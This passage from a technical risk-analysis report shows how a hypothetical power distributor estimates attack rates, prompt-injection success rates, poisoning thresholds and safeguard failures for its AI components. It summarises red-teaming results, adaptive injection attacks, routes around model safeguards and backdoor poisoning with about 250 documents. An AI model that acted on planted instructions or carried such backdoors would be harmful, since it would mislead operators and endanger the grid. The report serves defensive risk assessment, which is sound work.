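| Trader | 20% | −100 | 100 | Forecaster | −100 | Forecaster |

The better protection deters the saboteur, but the extortionist switches to the forecaster, and the forecaster's share of attackers rises from 20 to 70 percent. To turn these shares into rates, the distributor also needs to know how many attackers consider it each year, which has to come from records or experts. If the number is 2.5, λ falls from 2 to zero for the assistant and rises from 0.5 to 1.75 for the forecaster, so an analyst who studied only the assistant would overstate the benefit of the protection.

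Rios Insua and colleagues apply the full method to a simplified version of a real company that manages documents. A competitor considers flooding the company's website with traffic to win over its customers. Each attack costs the competitor €792 and carries a 0.2 percent chance of getting caught, which would cost about €2.4 million. In 1,000 simulations, the competitor always attacks an unprotected company, most often 29 or 30 times out of a possible 30. Weak and medium protection change the number of attacks, but only the strongest option, with a hundred times the capacity of the next best, reduces the probability of an attack to zero.

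That zero applies only within the model, which assumes that the only attacker is a competitor who wants market share. Someone with a grudge might still attack, and the simulation cannot include motives the analyst has not thought of.

### Whether a thinking adversary has a frequency

Attackers choose their targets and timing, which makes Braband's point that attacks are not random a deeper objection to λ. Unlike fires, attackers can move to another target when a company improves its defences. Last year's attack rate therefore reflects how they responded to last year's defences, and it may no longer hold once the operator acts on it. Attackers can also wait. In the electricity scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, a state-backed group enters a distributor's systems in advance and holds back the outage for a future crisis. The distributor might then record no outages for nine years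 and twenty in the tenth, when every neighbouring company is under attack too.

Most of this is consistent with adversarial risk analysis, which treats λ as a forecast for stated defences over a stated period, so λ can change when the defences do. The probability represents the defender's beliefs about the attacker and needn't match any long-run frequency. Even a short-lived forecast can be useful. In the example above, the distributor can use it to see that the forecaster should be protected at the same time as the assistant. Wang and Neil also show how a defender can revise the forecast after observing an attack, or only its consequences.

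Instead of forecasting what an opponent will do, game theory often assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. Banks and colleagues note that this leads to expensive protection against opponents who may be less ruthless or less calculating.

The reply is convincing for comparing defences, since an error in the number of attackers affects every option similarly. It is less convincing as proof that r is below a budget. Banks and colleagues concede that the opponent's choice is the hardest input to obtain, and the defender may not know how the opponent makes decisions. If attacks cluster in a crisis, an average over quiet and violent years describes neither kind of year accurately, so the distributor should calculate the risk for a crisis year separately, with its own λ.

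### Attackers who use AI

Most attempts on industrial equipment fail because the attacker doesn't understand the equipment. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached machinery, according to Help Net Security. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder set refrigeration valves so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but choosing one that would do this took knowledge of refrigeration. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its function for changing the plant's settings was unfinished.

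AI can supply some of that knowledge. In Monterrey, it helped an attacker with no previous interest in OT to recognise an industrial gateway. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that more recent tests showed Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

Sources disagree about how much this raises λ. A security executive quoted in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* says AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero". Dragos found that the models in Monterrey sped up publicly known methods but created no new techniques against control systems, and ordinary good passwords stopped the attack. The case is therefore better evidence that AI increases attempted attacks than that it increases successful ones. It also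 provides little evidence about the stronger models released since then.

λ can rise without any new attackers if more of the existing ones notice OT. Suppose ten intruders a year get into the distributor's office network and 2 percent of them go on to attack OT, so λ is 0.2. If AI tools point out the control systems to them and the share rises to 20 percent, λ becomes 2. The distributor's assistant is especially exposed to this change because it reads tickets from a business system that such intruders may already have reached.

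The attacker classes in IEC 62443 also become harder to apply, because skills and resources rise together from one class to the next. A petty criminal with a capable AI model may have level 2 resources and close to level 3 skills, and the standard has no level for that combination. The German railway method scores resources and know-how separately, so analysts who use it can test the effect by raising the know-how score for every group and seeing which targets change.

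Providers can restrict access to the models they host, and OpenAI banned accounts linked to the Mexican attacks. They can't do this once anyone can download a model and run it privately. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An operator that sees a new closed model succeed against industrial controllers should therefore expect attackers to have a similar model that no provider supervises in little more than half a year. The warning may be shorter, since attackers also get around the safeguards on closed models, as they did in Monterrey. Epoch's estimate covers cybersecurity in general, so the gap for OT could differ, but a yearly review of λ would still be too slow.

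Because λ is so uncertain, it helps to calculate how high it could go before the component exceeds its budget:

**λ_max = B / (p × g)**

With the distributor's middle estimates of p = 0.03 and g = 0.05, a budget of 0.01 blackouts a year allows 6.7 attempts a year. A threefold increase in attempts, from 2 to 6 a year, would just fit. If p is 0.09, the high end of the distributor's range, the limit falls to 2.2, and even a small increase in attempts would exceed the budget.

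## How likely an attack on the component is to succeed

The number of attempts the hypothetical distributor can tolerate depends heavily on p. Testers can estimate p by attacking the component themselves, so there is far more published data on p than on λ, though much of that data describes weaker attackers than an operator should expect.

### Attack success rate

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal:

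**ASR = successful attempts / all attempts**

An estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed means little unless testers state what the attacker knows, which inputs the attacker can change, how many tries are allowed, which safeguards are switched on and what counts as success. For an AI assistant that advises operators on which breakers to open, success could mean getting it to recommend the wrong one.

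Some testers instead measure the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which can be much higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests on its model Claude Fable 5.1, includes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Against an older model, Opus 5, 2.68 percent of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once on 27 of the 40 tasks (68 percent). The 2.68 percent figure fits a λ that counts single attempts, and the 68 percent figure fits one that counts campaigns.

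### Security evaluation curves

Attackers also differ in how far they can change an input. A security evaluation curve plots a model's performance against attack strength, such as the size of the change to each input or the number of false records in the training data. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, recommends using these curves to compare defences fairly, since performance may decline gradually or collapse as attacks get stronger. An operator can also base a requirement on the curve. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) gives one version, in which performance must not drop by more than δ under any attack of strength ε or less.

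Camacho and colleagues take p from a published curve, which plots a model's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits against the strength of an attack. The attack shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. At a strength of 0.06, accuracy is about 0.87 without a defence and 0.93 with any of three defences. They use the error rate as p, so p is about 0.13 without a defence and 0.07 with one.

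That error includes digits the model would have misread anyway. If it misreads 2 percent without an attack, the attack accounts for 0.11 of the 0.13. p is then the share of the digits the model would otherwise have read correctly that the attack makes it misread, which is 0.11/0.98 ≈ 0.11 undefended and 0.05/0.98 ≈ 0.05 defended. The distributor's anomaly detector doesn't need this correction because its p includes ordinary misses.

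A bigger problem is that the data are handwritten digits. Nobody can convert a change in grey levels into a false thermometer reading, so an operator has to draw a new curve in units that matter to its own attackers. Suppose the distributor tests its load forecaster with false temperatures and counts an attempt as successful if the forecast is wrong by more than 100 megawatts:

| Shift in temperature | Share of attempts | Success rate |
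|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 °C | 60% | 1% |
| 1 to 3 °C | 30% | 5% |
| 3 to 6 °C | 10% | 30% |

Weighting each success rate by its share of attempts gives p = 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.051. More than half of this comes from the largest shifts. A plausibility check that rejected every shift above 3 °C would cut p to 0.021, provided attackers didn't switch to smaller ones.

The curve also depends on the attack. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks attacks by the curves they produce against the same models, with more effective attacks producing lower curves. The digit curve comes from a single type of attack, so a more effective one could raise p above 0.13.

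Camacho and colleagues express the uncertainty in p as a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, that peaks at the measured value. If 13 of 100 attempts succeed, the 95 percent range is roughly 0.08 to 0.21. If 1,300 of 10,000 succeed, it narrows to about 0.12 to 0.14. More attempts of the same kind make the estimate more precise but not more relevant to a power grid.

### What a run of failed attacks supports

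The upper bound that the distributor calculated from 30 failed attempts follows from a general formula for 95 percent confidence, in which (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that n independent attempts all fail:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

Testers need 59 attempts without a success to support a claim that the chance that an attempt succeeds is below 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. If one attempt succeeds, they need 93 attempts in total to support the 5 percent claim.

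Attack attempts are often less independent than they appear. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on web browsing with its strongest safeguards on, making ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and none succeeded. Treating these as 1,100 independent trials puts p below 0.27 percent. But if attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 110 independent trials, and the bound rises to 2.7 percent. The distributor would therefore learn more from testing 300 different combinations of ticket, procedure and grid condition than from testing ten combinations 30 times each.

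### Repeated attempts

As in the earlier example of 20 tickets, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

A 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 63 percent over 100 attempts. Measured rates usually rise more slowly than that. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a 2025 model from the security company Gray Swan:

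| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If half of all scenarios had a 2 percent chance of being broken per attempt and the other half could never be broken, the average chance would be 1 percent, but 100 attempts on each scenario would break only 43 percent of them.

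The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because attackers may learn from each failure. A safer estimate measures success over the number of attempts an attacker is likely to get before someone notices. On Gray Swan's figures, a rule that blocked an account after ten suspicious tickets would cut an attacker's chance of success from 63 to 34 percent, if the attacker had no other account.

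### Fixed and adaptive attacks

These bounds cover only the attacks that the testers tried. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which hidden text tries to make a model use a tool unrelated to its task. The attackers were 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 20 tries each, or 320 in total. In the main comparison, agents running on three weaker Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, within 150 tries. By the formula above, that result supports a success rate below 3 percent. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded against the same target in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within all 320.

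A fixed attack replays text written in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or revised in response to it. Several studies have compared the two on the same targets:

- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested published defences, including MetaSecAlign, a method of training a model to ignore injected instructions.
- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model and recorded the best fixed and the best adaptive attack on each.
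- *BrowseSafe++* (2026) set 1,024 tasks for seven web-browsing agents, starting with a fixed injection and then allowing up to 64 attempts in total.
- *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model.

| Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Average of defences on a small model | 21.7% | 41.8% |
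| Seven browsing agents | 0.5–4% | 31–95% |
| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Part of the increase for the browsing agents comes from the attacker having more tries. But an operator who estimated p from the fixed attacks would still be wrong by a factor of ten or more for most of these agents.

Progent's result is encouraging but rests on one handwritten attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence for defences outside the model. It tested nine set-ups meant to keep secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked the model's replies, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. That would put p below 0.02 percent if the attacks were independent.

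The distributor can't copy that filter directly, because a program can search a reply for a known password but can't easily tell a wrong switching recommendation from a right one. The nearest equivalent is a substation interlock, which lowers g instead of p.

*BrowseSafe++* found that adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41 percent of tasks where the attacker wanted a false answer, but on only 8 percent where the attacker needed the agent to change something. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 81 and 29 percent. The distributor's assistant is purely advisory, so the higher figures are relevant.

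### Rates in laboratories' system cards

System cards provide some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports a Gray Swan test with 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
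|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent.

Such figures go out of date quickly. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave the success rate of prompt injection attacks on Opus 5 as 2.0 percent at 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8 percent, after Gray Swan had updated its attacks and Anthropic had changed the set-up so that safeguards passed some requests to an older model. The September figures also describe an earlier version, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose new card is reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

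These attacks were also a fixed set, and Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set can give a false sense of security. Gray Swan later trained a stronger adaptive attacker for the 40 coding tasks. The share of successful attempts against Opus 5 rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent, and the attacker succeeded at least once on every task. Extra filters that inspect incoming text reduced the share to 18.21 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on all 40 tasks.

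Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same 40 tasks and real attackers seldom know their target so well. That is a fair objection to using 91 percent as p for an ordinary attacker, but it is weaker if the distributor uses a model that anyone can download, since an attacker can practise on a copy. Utilities may prefer such models because they can run them on their own premises. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the three downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each failed in 99 of 100 scenarios.

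An attacker may reach a different model from the one named. The stronger attacker succeeded in 57 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 without the extra filters. Every success came through Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a cybersecurity safeguard blocks a request, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A utility's tickets about control-network faults might trigger the same switch, so testers should attack the complete product with realistic tickets.

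Results from one kind of task don't carry over to another, and none of the tests described here involves a control room. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, while in a test where the model operated a graphical screen, 17.8 percent succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Laboratories also choose different tests. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only one setting and known attacks, and gives a score in which higher is better, unlike an attack success rate.

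### Poisoned training data

For poisoning, attack strength is the amount of false data that the attacker gets into training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, which disrupted the model's output. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this reliably, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

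Diluting the poison in a larger training set therefore gives little protection. The result also changes how an analyst should estimate the benefit of a filter. If a filter catches 80 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 400 gets about 80 through, which is probably too few, but one who plants 1,500 gets about 300 through, which is probably enough. The filter forces the attacker to plant five times as many documents to get the same number through, so p depends on whether the attacker can do that and doesn't simply fall by 80 percent.

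The number 250 applies to a simple backdoor in fairly small language models. A load forecaster retrained on three years of hourly readings learns from about 26,000 records, and nobody can infer from these experiments how many an attacker would have to falsify. The distributor could find out by training test copies with 10, 100 and 1,000 false records and plotting the results as a security evaluation curve.

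### Certified robustness

Testers can find attacks that work but can never try them all. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a limited size can change a model's answer. One of the main methods is randomized smoothing, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the model on every copy and return the most common answer.
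3. From the counts, calculate p_A, a cautious low estimate of the chance of the most common answer, and p_B, a cautious high estimate for the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius R within which the answer cannot change.

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the formula for the radius:

**R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

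The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs. Suppose the distributor has a model that warns whether tomorrow's peak demand will exceed capacity, using 24 hourly temperatures in units of 5 °C. With a radius of 1.16, shifting one reading by up to 5.8 °C, or all 24 by up to 1.2 °C, would not change the warning. This holds for every attack of that size, including those not yet invented. With 1,000 inputs, the same radius would cover a shift of only 0.18 °C in each.

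The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, nor does it cover poisoning, theft or tampering with the model itself. A certified answer can still be wrong, and noise can make the model less accurate. The guarantee offers very little protection for the switching assistant, because a false sentence in a ticket isn't a small numerical change.

The guarantee is also statistical. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.1 percent risk of error. At those settings, the radius for σ = 0.5 could not exceed about 1.6, even if all 10,000 copies gave the same answer. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that a 0.1 percent error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that running a model thousands of times per image takes too much computation. The first objection seems overstated for a risk budget in which λ may be wrong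 by a factor of ten. The second depends on the use, since an hourly forecast leaves time for 10,000 runs of a small model, but a detector that checks thousands of messages a second does not.

Researchers report results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right with a guarantee that no change up to a given size, called the radius, will alter its answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Certified accuracy for a strong earlier method falls from 69.8 percent at a radius of 0.5 to 29.2 percent at 3.0, where the radius limits the sum of all changes to the input. The paper's new method improves on standard smoothing and is nearly ten times as fast. *LipNeXt* limits how fast a model's output can change with its input, instead of using random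 noise, and extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. Both advances are impressive, but the results are for photographs.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a system closer to infrastructure, attacking a smoothed intrusion detector with inputs designed to fool a different model. The share of initially correct answers that stayed correct under attack was higher than the certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because certified accuracy also includes ordinary mistakes and declined answers among the failures.

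If an operator calculates both on the same inputs and for attacks of the same size, they give a lower and an upper limit for p:

**share of answers wrong under tested attacks ≤ p ≤ 1 − certified accuracy**

If a component still gives correct answers for 90 percent of inputs under test attacks, and its certified accuracy is 60 percent, the probability p that an attack succeeds is between 0.1 and 0.4. This range counts inputs the component would get wrong even without an attack. Testing with better attacks can raise the lower limit, and better certificates can reduce the upper one.

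### From mixed evidence to a range

No certificate covers the distributor's assistant, so the distributor has to combine its own tests with results from elsewhere to estimate a range for p. It counts a whole campaign as one attempt and groups attackers by how they prepare. In its own tests, 3 of 300 attacks copied from published sources succeed. A hired team that adapts its tickets succeeds in 4 of 40 campaigns.

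The distributor's only results for attackers who practise on a copy of the assistant are published ones. It takes its low and middle estimates, 0.13 and 0.34, from the tests on Gemini 4 Argon. Its high estimate is 0.95, because Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 38 of 40 tasks against Fable 5.1 without the extra filters. The distributor's experts estimated the shares of attempts.

| Attacker | Share of attempts | Low | Middle | High |
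|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies published attacks | 80% | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| Adapts the attack | 15% | 0.035 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Practises on a copy | 5% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.014** | **0.040** | **0.10** |

The low and high figures in the first two rows are 5 and 95 percent confidence bounds. The total is close to the range of 0.01 to 0.09 that the distributor assumed before it had any tests. The distributor should record the date and the version of the assistant with the estimate. If g also differs between the rows, it should keep them separate when calculating r.

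With two attempts a year and g = 0.05, keeping to a limit of 0.01 blackouts a year means p can be at most 0.01 / (2 × 0.05) = 0.1, and the high estimate is only just within that. If attackers who practise on a copy of the assistant made up 20 percent of attempts instead of 5, with fewer attackers using published attacks, the middle estimate would rise to 0.09 and the high one to 0.24. Another thousand tests with published attacks would hardly help, because attackers who use them contribute only about a fifth of the high estimate. The distributor would learn more by giving the hired team a copy of the assistant and several weeks to practise on it.

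## From a compromised component to a failure of the service

So far the hypothetical distributor has assumed a g of 0.05 for its switching assistant, meaning that one compromise in twenty causes a ten-hour blackout. Engineers have long analysed the kinds of safeguards that determine such a figure. The main difficulty is that one trick may defeat several of them at once.

### Three safeguards in a row

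Suppose an attacker has misled the assistant into recommending that the operator close a breaker onto a line that a repair crew has earthed. Three safeguards remain. The operator may reject the recommendation, or a substation interlock may block the command. If the breaker closes anyway, it causes a short circuit, and a protection relay, which detects abnormal currents, should disconnect only that line before the fault blacks out the whole area.

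A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards through the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen (an AND gate), the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough (an OR gate), the probability is one minus the chance that none of them happens. Both rules assume the events are independent.

| Event | How it comes about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
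| Blackout | All three of: approval, interlock failure, relay failure | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| Operator approves | Basic event | 0.5 |
| Interlock lets the command through | Either of: no rule, bypass | 1 − (0.6 × 0.833) = 0.5 |
| No rule covers the action | Basic event | 0.4 |
| Technicians have bypassed the interlock | Basic event | 0.167 |
| Relay fails to contain the fault | Basic event | 0.2 |

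The relay seldom breaks, but the value of 0.2 is fairly high because engineers set the relay for the network's usual arrangement, and a repair changes that arrangement.

The tree also helps compare repairs. If the distributor forbade technicians to bypass the interlock, g would fall from 0.05 to 0.04, whereas it would fall to 0.017 if the distributor wrote rules for every dangerous action but still allowed the bypass.

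### Routes around the safeguards

An attack graph runs the other way, from the attacker towards the failure. Each point is a position the attacker has reached, and each arrow is a step with its own chance of success.

A misled assistant can cause the blackout through the operator, the interlock and the relay, with a probability of 0.05. The assistant also reads internal procedures, so a planted instruction could make it copy the login steps for an engineering workstation into a ticket that the attacker can see. If the attacker then gets into the workstation one time in ten, and from there causes the blackout directly one time in five, this second path has a probability of only 0.02, but it avoids the operator and the interlock. If the attacker tries both paths and they are independent, g is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.069. An analyst could add the second path to the fault tree, but is more likely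 to think of it when starting from the attacker.

Attackers have already targeted the equipment directly. FrostyGoop, malware discovered in 2024, used Modbus, a common industrial protocol, to disrupt a municipal heating system in Ukraine. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) reports that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for two days.

Analysts can only draw attack paths through connections they know about, and the documentation of old plants is often out of date or missing. Huang and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to reconstruct a system's architecture from diagrams, propose attack paths and calculate risk from them. Fourteen experienced practitioners found it useful and reliable, but that doesn't show that the calculated probabilities are right. In the FrostyGoop case, public documents lacked the firewall rules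 and the exact location of the remote access gateways, which largely determine whether a path exists. An operator could use such a tool to find paths worth checking, then have someone check them against the actual network.

### One cause behind several failures

The operator, the interlock and the relay may not fail independently. The operator checks recommendations against a network diagram, and engineers use the same diagram to write the interlock's rules and calculate the relay's settings. If an attacker has altered the diagram, all three can fail together, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

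A Bayesian network can represent this. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives each event a table with its probability for every combination of its causes. The probability of a complete set of outcomes is then the product of the entries, as Wang and Neil explain:

**P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ)**

Suppose the attacker has altered the diagram in one compromise out of ten:

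| | Diagram altered (10%) | Diagram correct (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Interlock lets the command through | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Relay fails to contain the fault | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.587 | 0.030 | **0.086** |

Each safeguard fails as often as in the fault tree, but g is 0.086 instead of 0.05. With the old g, the assistant only just met the budget of 0.01 blackouts a year at the distributor's high estimate for p, 0.10. With the new g, it meets the budget only if p is at most 0.058, so it no longer passes at the high estimate.

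An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards from a blackout to its cause. Given that a blackout has happened, the chance that the attacker had altered the diagram is 0.1 × 0.587 / 0.086, or about two thirds. If the distributor kept a protected copy of the diagram that no attacker could alter, g would fall to 0.030. Keeping this copy might well cost less than adding a second relay, which would need its settings from the same diagram.

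### Measuring each safeguard

To estimate these probabilities, engineers can list the dangerous switching actions, check which ones the interlock blocks, and simulate the resulting faults to see whether the relay contains them. For the operator, the distributor has to run drills with planted recommendations. If operators approve 20 of 40, the 95 percent range for the true share is about 0.34 to 0.66, which puts g in the simple fault tree between 0.034 and 0.066.

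A drill may give an overly favourable figure, because operators are more alert when they know about it. In daily work, a long run of good recommendations makes people less likely to question the next one. Thapa and colleagues point out that this automation bias is older than language models, but that persuasive outputs make it harder for operators to judge how far to trust a system. The distributor could plant a few harmless errors in ordinary shifts, as long as something stops them before they reach a breaker.

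Safeguards that depend on people also need time. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure is the time from the first unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, including the time to confirm an alert, interpret it, get approval and act. Suppose a false load forecast will leave the distributor short of power at 6 p.m. Staff notice the error at 3 p.m., take an hour to confirm it, an hour to get approval and half an hour to buy more power. They finish at 5:30, with 30 minutes to spare. With a slightly more accurate detector that raised the alarm at 4 p.m., they would finish at 6:30, after the shortage had begun.

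### How large the loss is

An event tree divides a compromise into its possible outcomes, each with a probability and a loss. For a compromised load forecaster, the distributor might expect staff to notice the false forecast in time in 70 percent of cases. In another 29 percent, it has to buy emergency power for $400,000. In the last 1 percent, nobody has power to sell, and a blackout costs customers $30 million. The average loss per compromise is $116,000 + $300,000 = $416,000. Almost three quarters of it comes from the rarest outcome, so an error in that 1 percent changes the average more than a proportionally equal error in the price of emergency power.

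The loss from a blackout depends mainly on how long it lasts. The distributor's ten-hour blackout leaves 1,500 megawatt-hours undelivered and costs customers $30 million. If crews could restore half the homes after two hours, 900 megawatt-hours would go undelivered and the loss would be $18 million. If staff no longer trusted their diagrams and had to inspect every substation, the blackout might last 24 hours and cost $72 million.

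So g and the loss can rise together. Suppose a blackout costs $72 million if the diagram was altered and $18 million if it wasn't. The attacker alters the diagram in only 10 percent of compromises, so averaging over compromises gives a loss of $23 million. But altered diagrams cause about two thirds of the blackouts, so the average loss per blackout is about $55 million. An analyst who estimates g and the loss separately and multiplies the averages would underestimate the risk by more than half.

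### Simulating a whole system

These calculations become unwieldy when a system has many components and several kinds of attacker. Camacho and colleagues simulate the whole system instead. They divide it into blocks of hardware or software and arrange them in levels much like those of the Purdue model. Links between blocks show where an attack can spread. For each type of attack, the analyst supplies two sets of probabilities.

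Each entry probability is the chance that the attack enters through a particular block or combination of blocks, and these probabilities add up to one. Ten possible entry points have 1,023 combinations, so the analyst can simplify by assuming that an attack enters either through all of them or through one chosen at random.

A non-protection probability is the chance that a block fails to withstand an attack. Each block has one for attacks from outside and one for attacks from each linked block. For an AI component that attackers can reach from outside, the probability for outside attacks corresponds to p. The probabilities for blocks deeper in the system contribute to g.

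To simulate one year, the computer:

1. draws the number of attacks of each type;
2. draws an entry point for each attack and decides at random whether the block withstands it;
3. tries to spread the attack from every compromised block to the blocks linked to it, with several passes if the links form loops;
4. draws a loss for each compromised block and combines the losses;
5. adds up the losses from all attacks in the year.

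Different kinds of loss need different rules in step 4. Repair costs add up across blocks, but only the longest downtime counts, because a system can be down for several reasons at the same time.

Simulating thousands of years produces a loss exceedance curve, as in FAIR. The share of attacks that compromise each block also shows where the system is weakest.

To choose controls, the analyst repeats the simulation for every set that the owner can afford. Each set changes the probabilities and the losses. The best set has the highest expected utility:

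**u = 1 − exp(ρ × (loss + cost of controls))**

The constant ρ expresses how strongly the owner wants to avoid large losses. Camacho and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁷ per euro. At this value, a loss of €1 million counts about 5 percent more than ten losses of €100,000, so the owner is almost risk-neutral.

Twenty possible controls can be combined into over a million sets, too many to simulate. The suggested shortcut for such cases assumes that each control multiplies the chance of any loss by a fixed factor. Two controls that each halve the chance would together cut it to a quarter. This gives sensible diminishing returns but overstates the benefit of two controls that stop the same attacks.

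Another weakness is that the simulation draws new non-protection probabilities for every attack, even though the analyst's uncertainty is largely about a fixed property of the system. Suppose a block's probability is fixed at either 0 or 0.2, and the analyst considers both equally likely. If the simulation draws a new value for each of 30 attacks in a year, nearly every year has around three successful attacks. If it draws once a year, half of the years have none and the other half have about six. Both methods give the same average, but drawing for every attack understates the worst years. An operator could correct this by drawing the probabilities once for each simulated year.

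### The self-driving fleet

Camacho and colleagues apply the method to a company that rents out self-driving cars. The case simplifies a real one and lies outside the infrastructure sectors, but it is one of the few worked examples in which AI components appear as blocks. The figures come from the version of the paper they posted in January 2024.

Each car has three blocks. Attackers can reach the perception system, which detects other cars and obstacles, and the location system, which includes satellite navigation. Either one gives them access to the decision system, which sets speed and direction. The threats are denial of service, malicious supplier updates, radio jamming, and attacks that fool the machine-learning models, for example with altered traffic signs. A model of the attackers' choices predicts how often a terrorist group or a criminal gang would target this company rather than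 either of two competitors.

Suppose, for example, that the terrorist group attacks the perception system's model. Without new controls, the attack succeeds with an average probability of 0.96. It then spreads to the decision system with the same probability, so it gets that far 92 percent of the time. The attack costs an average of €24,000 in stolen data and similar losses, €30,000 in damaged equipment and €9,000 for 90 hours off the road. Basic insurance pays €19,500 of this.

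The company can spend €3,400 and must buy at least the basic insurance. It can add any of three controls: a firewall and gateway (€1,250), a module that hardens the machine-learning models (€300), and a package of patch management, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning (€1,750). There are 16 combinations of controls and insurance, and the company can afford 12. The best combination is the hardening module and the patch package with basic insurance, which costs €2,300.

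| | Basic insurance only | Best set of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a year without loss | 0% | 17.4% |
| 95% VaR | €1,320,000 | €59,520 |
| 95% CVaR | €1,498,000 | €72,756 |

The budget strongly affects this choice. All three controls with basic insurance would cost €3,450, which is €50 over budget, so the method excludes that combination. A company using the method should also run it on sets that cost slightly more than its budget.

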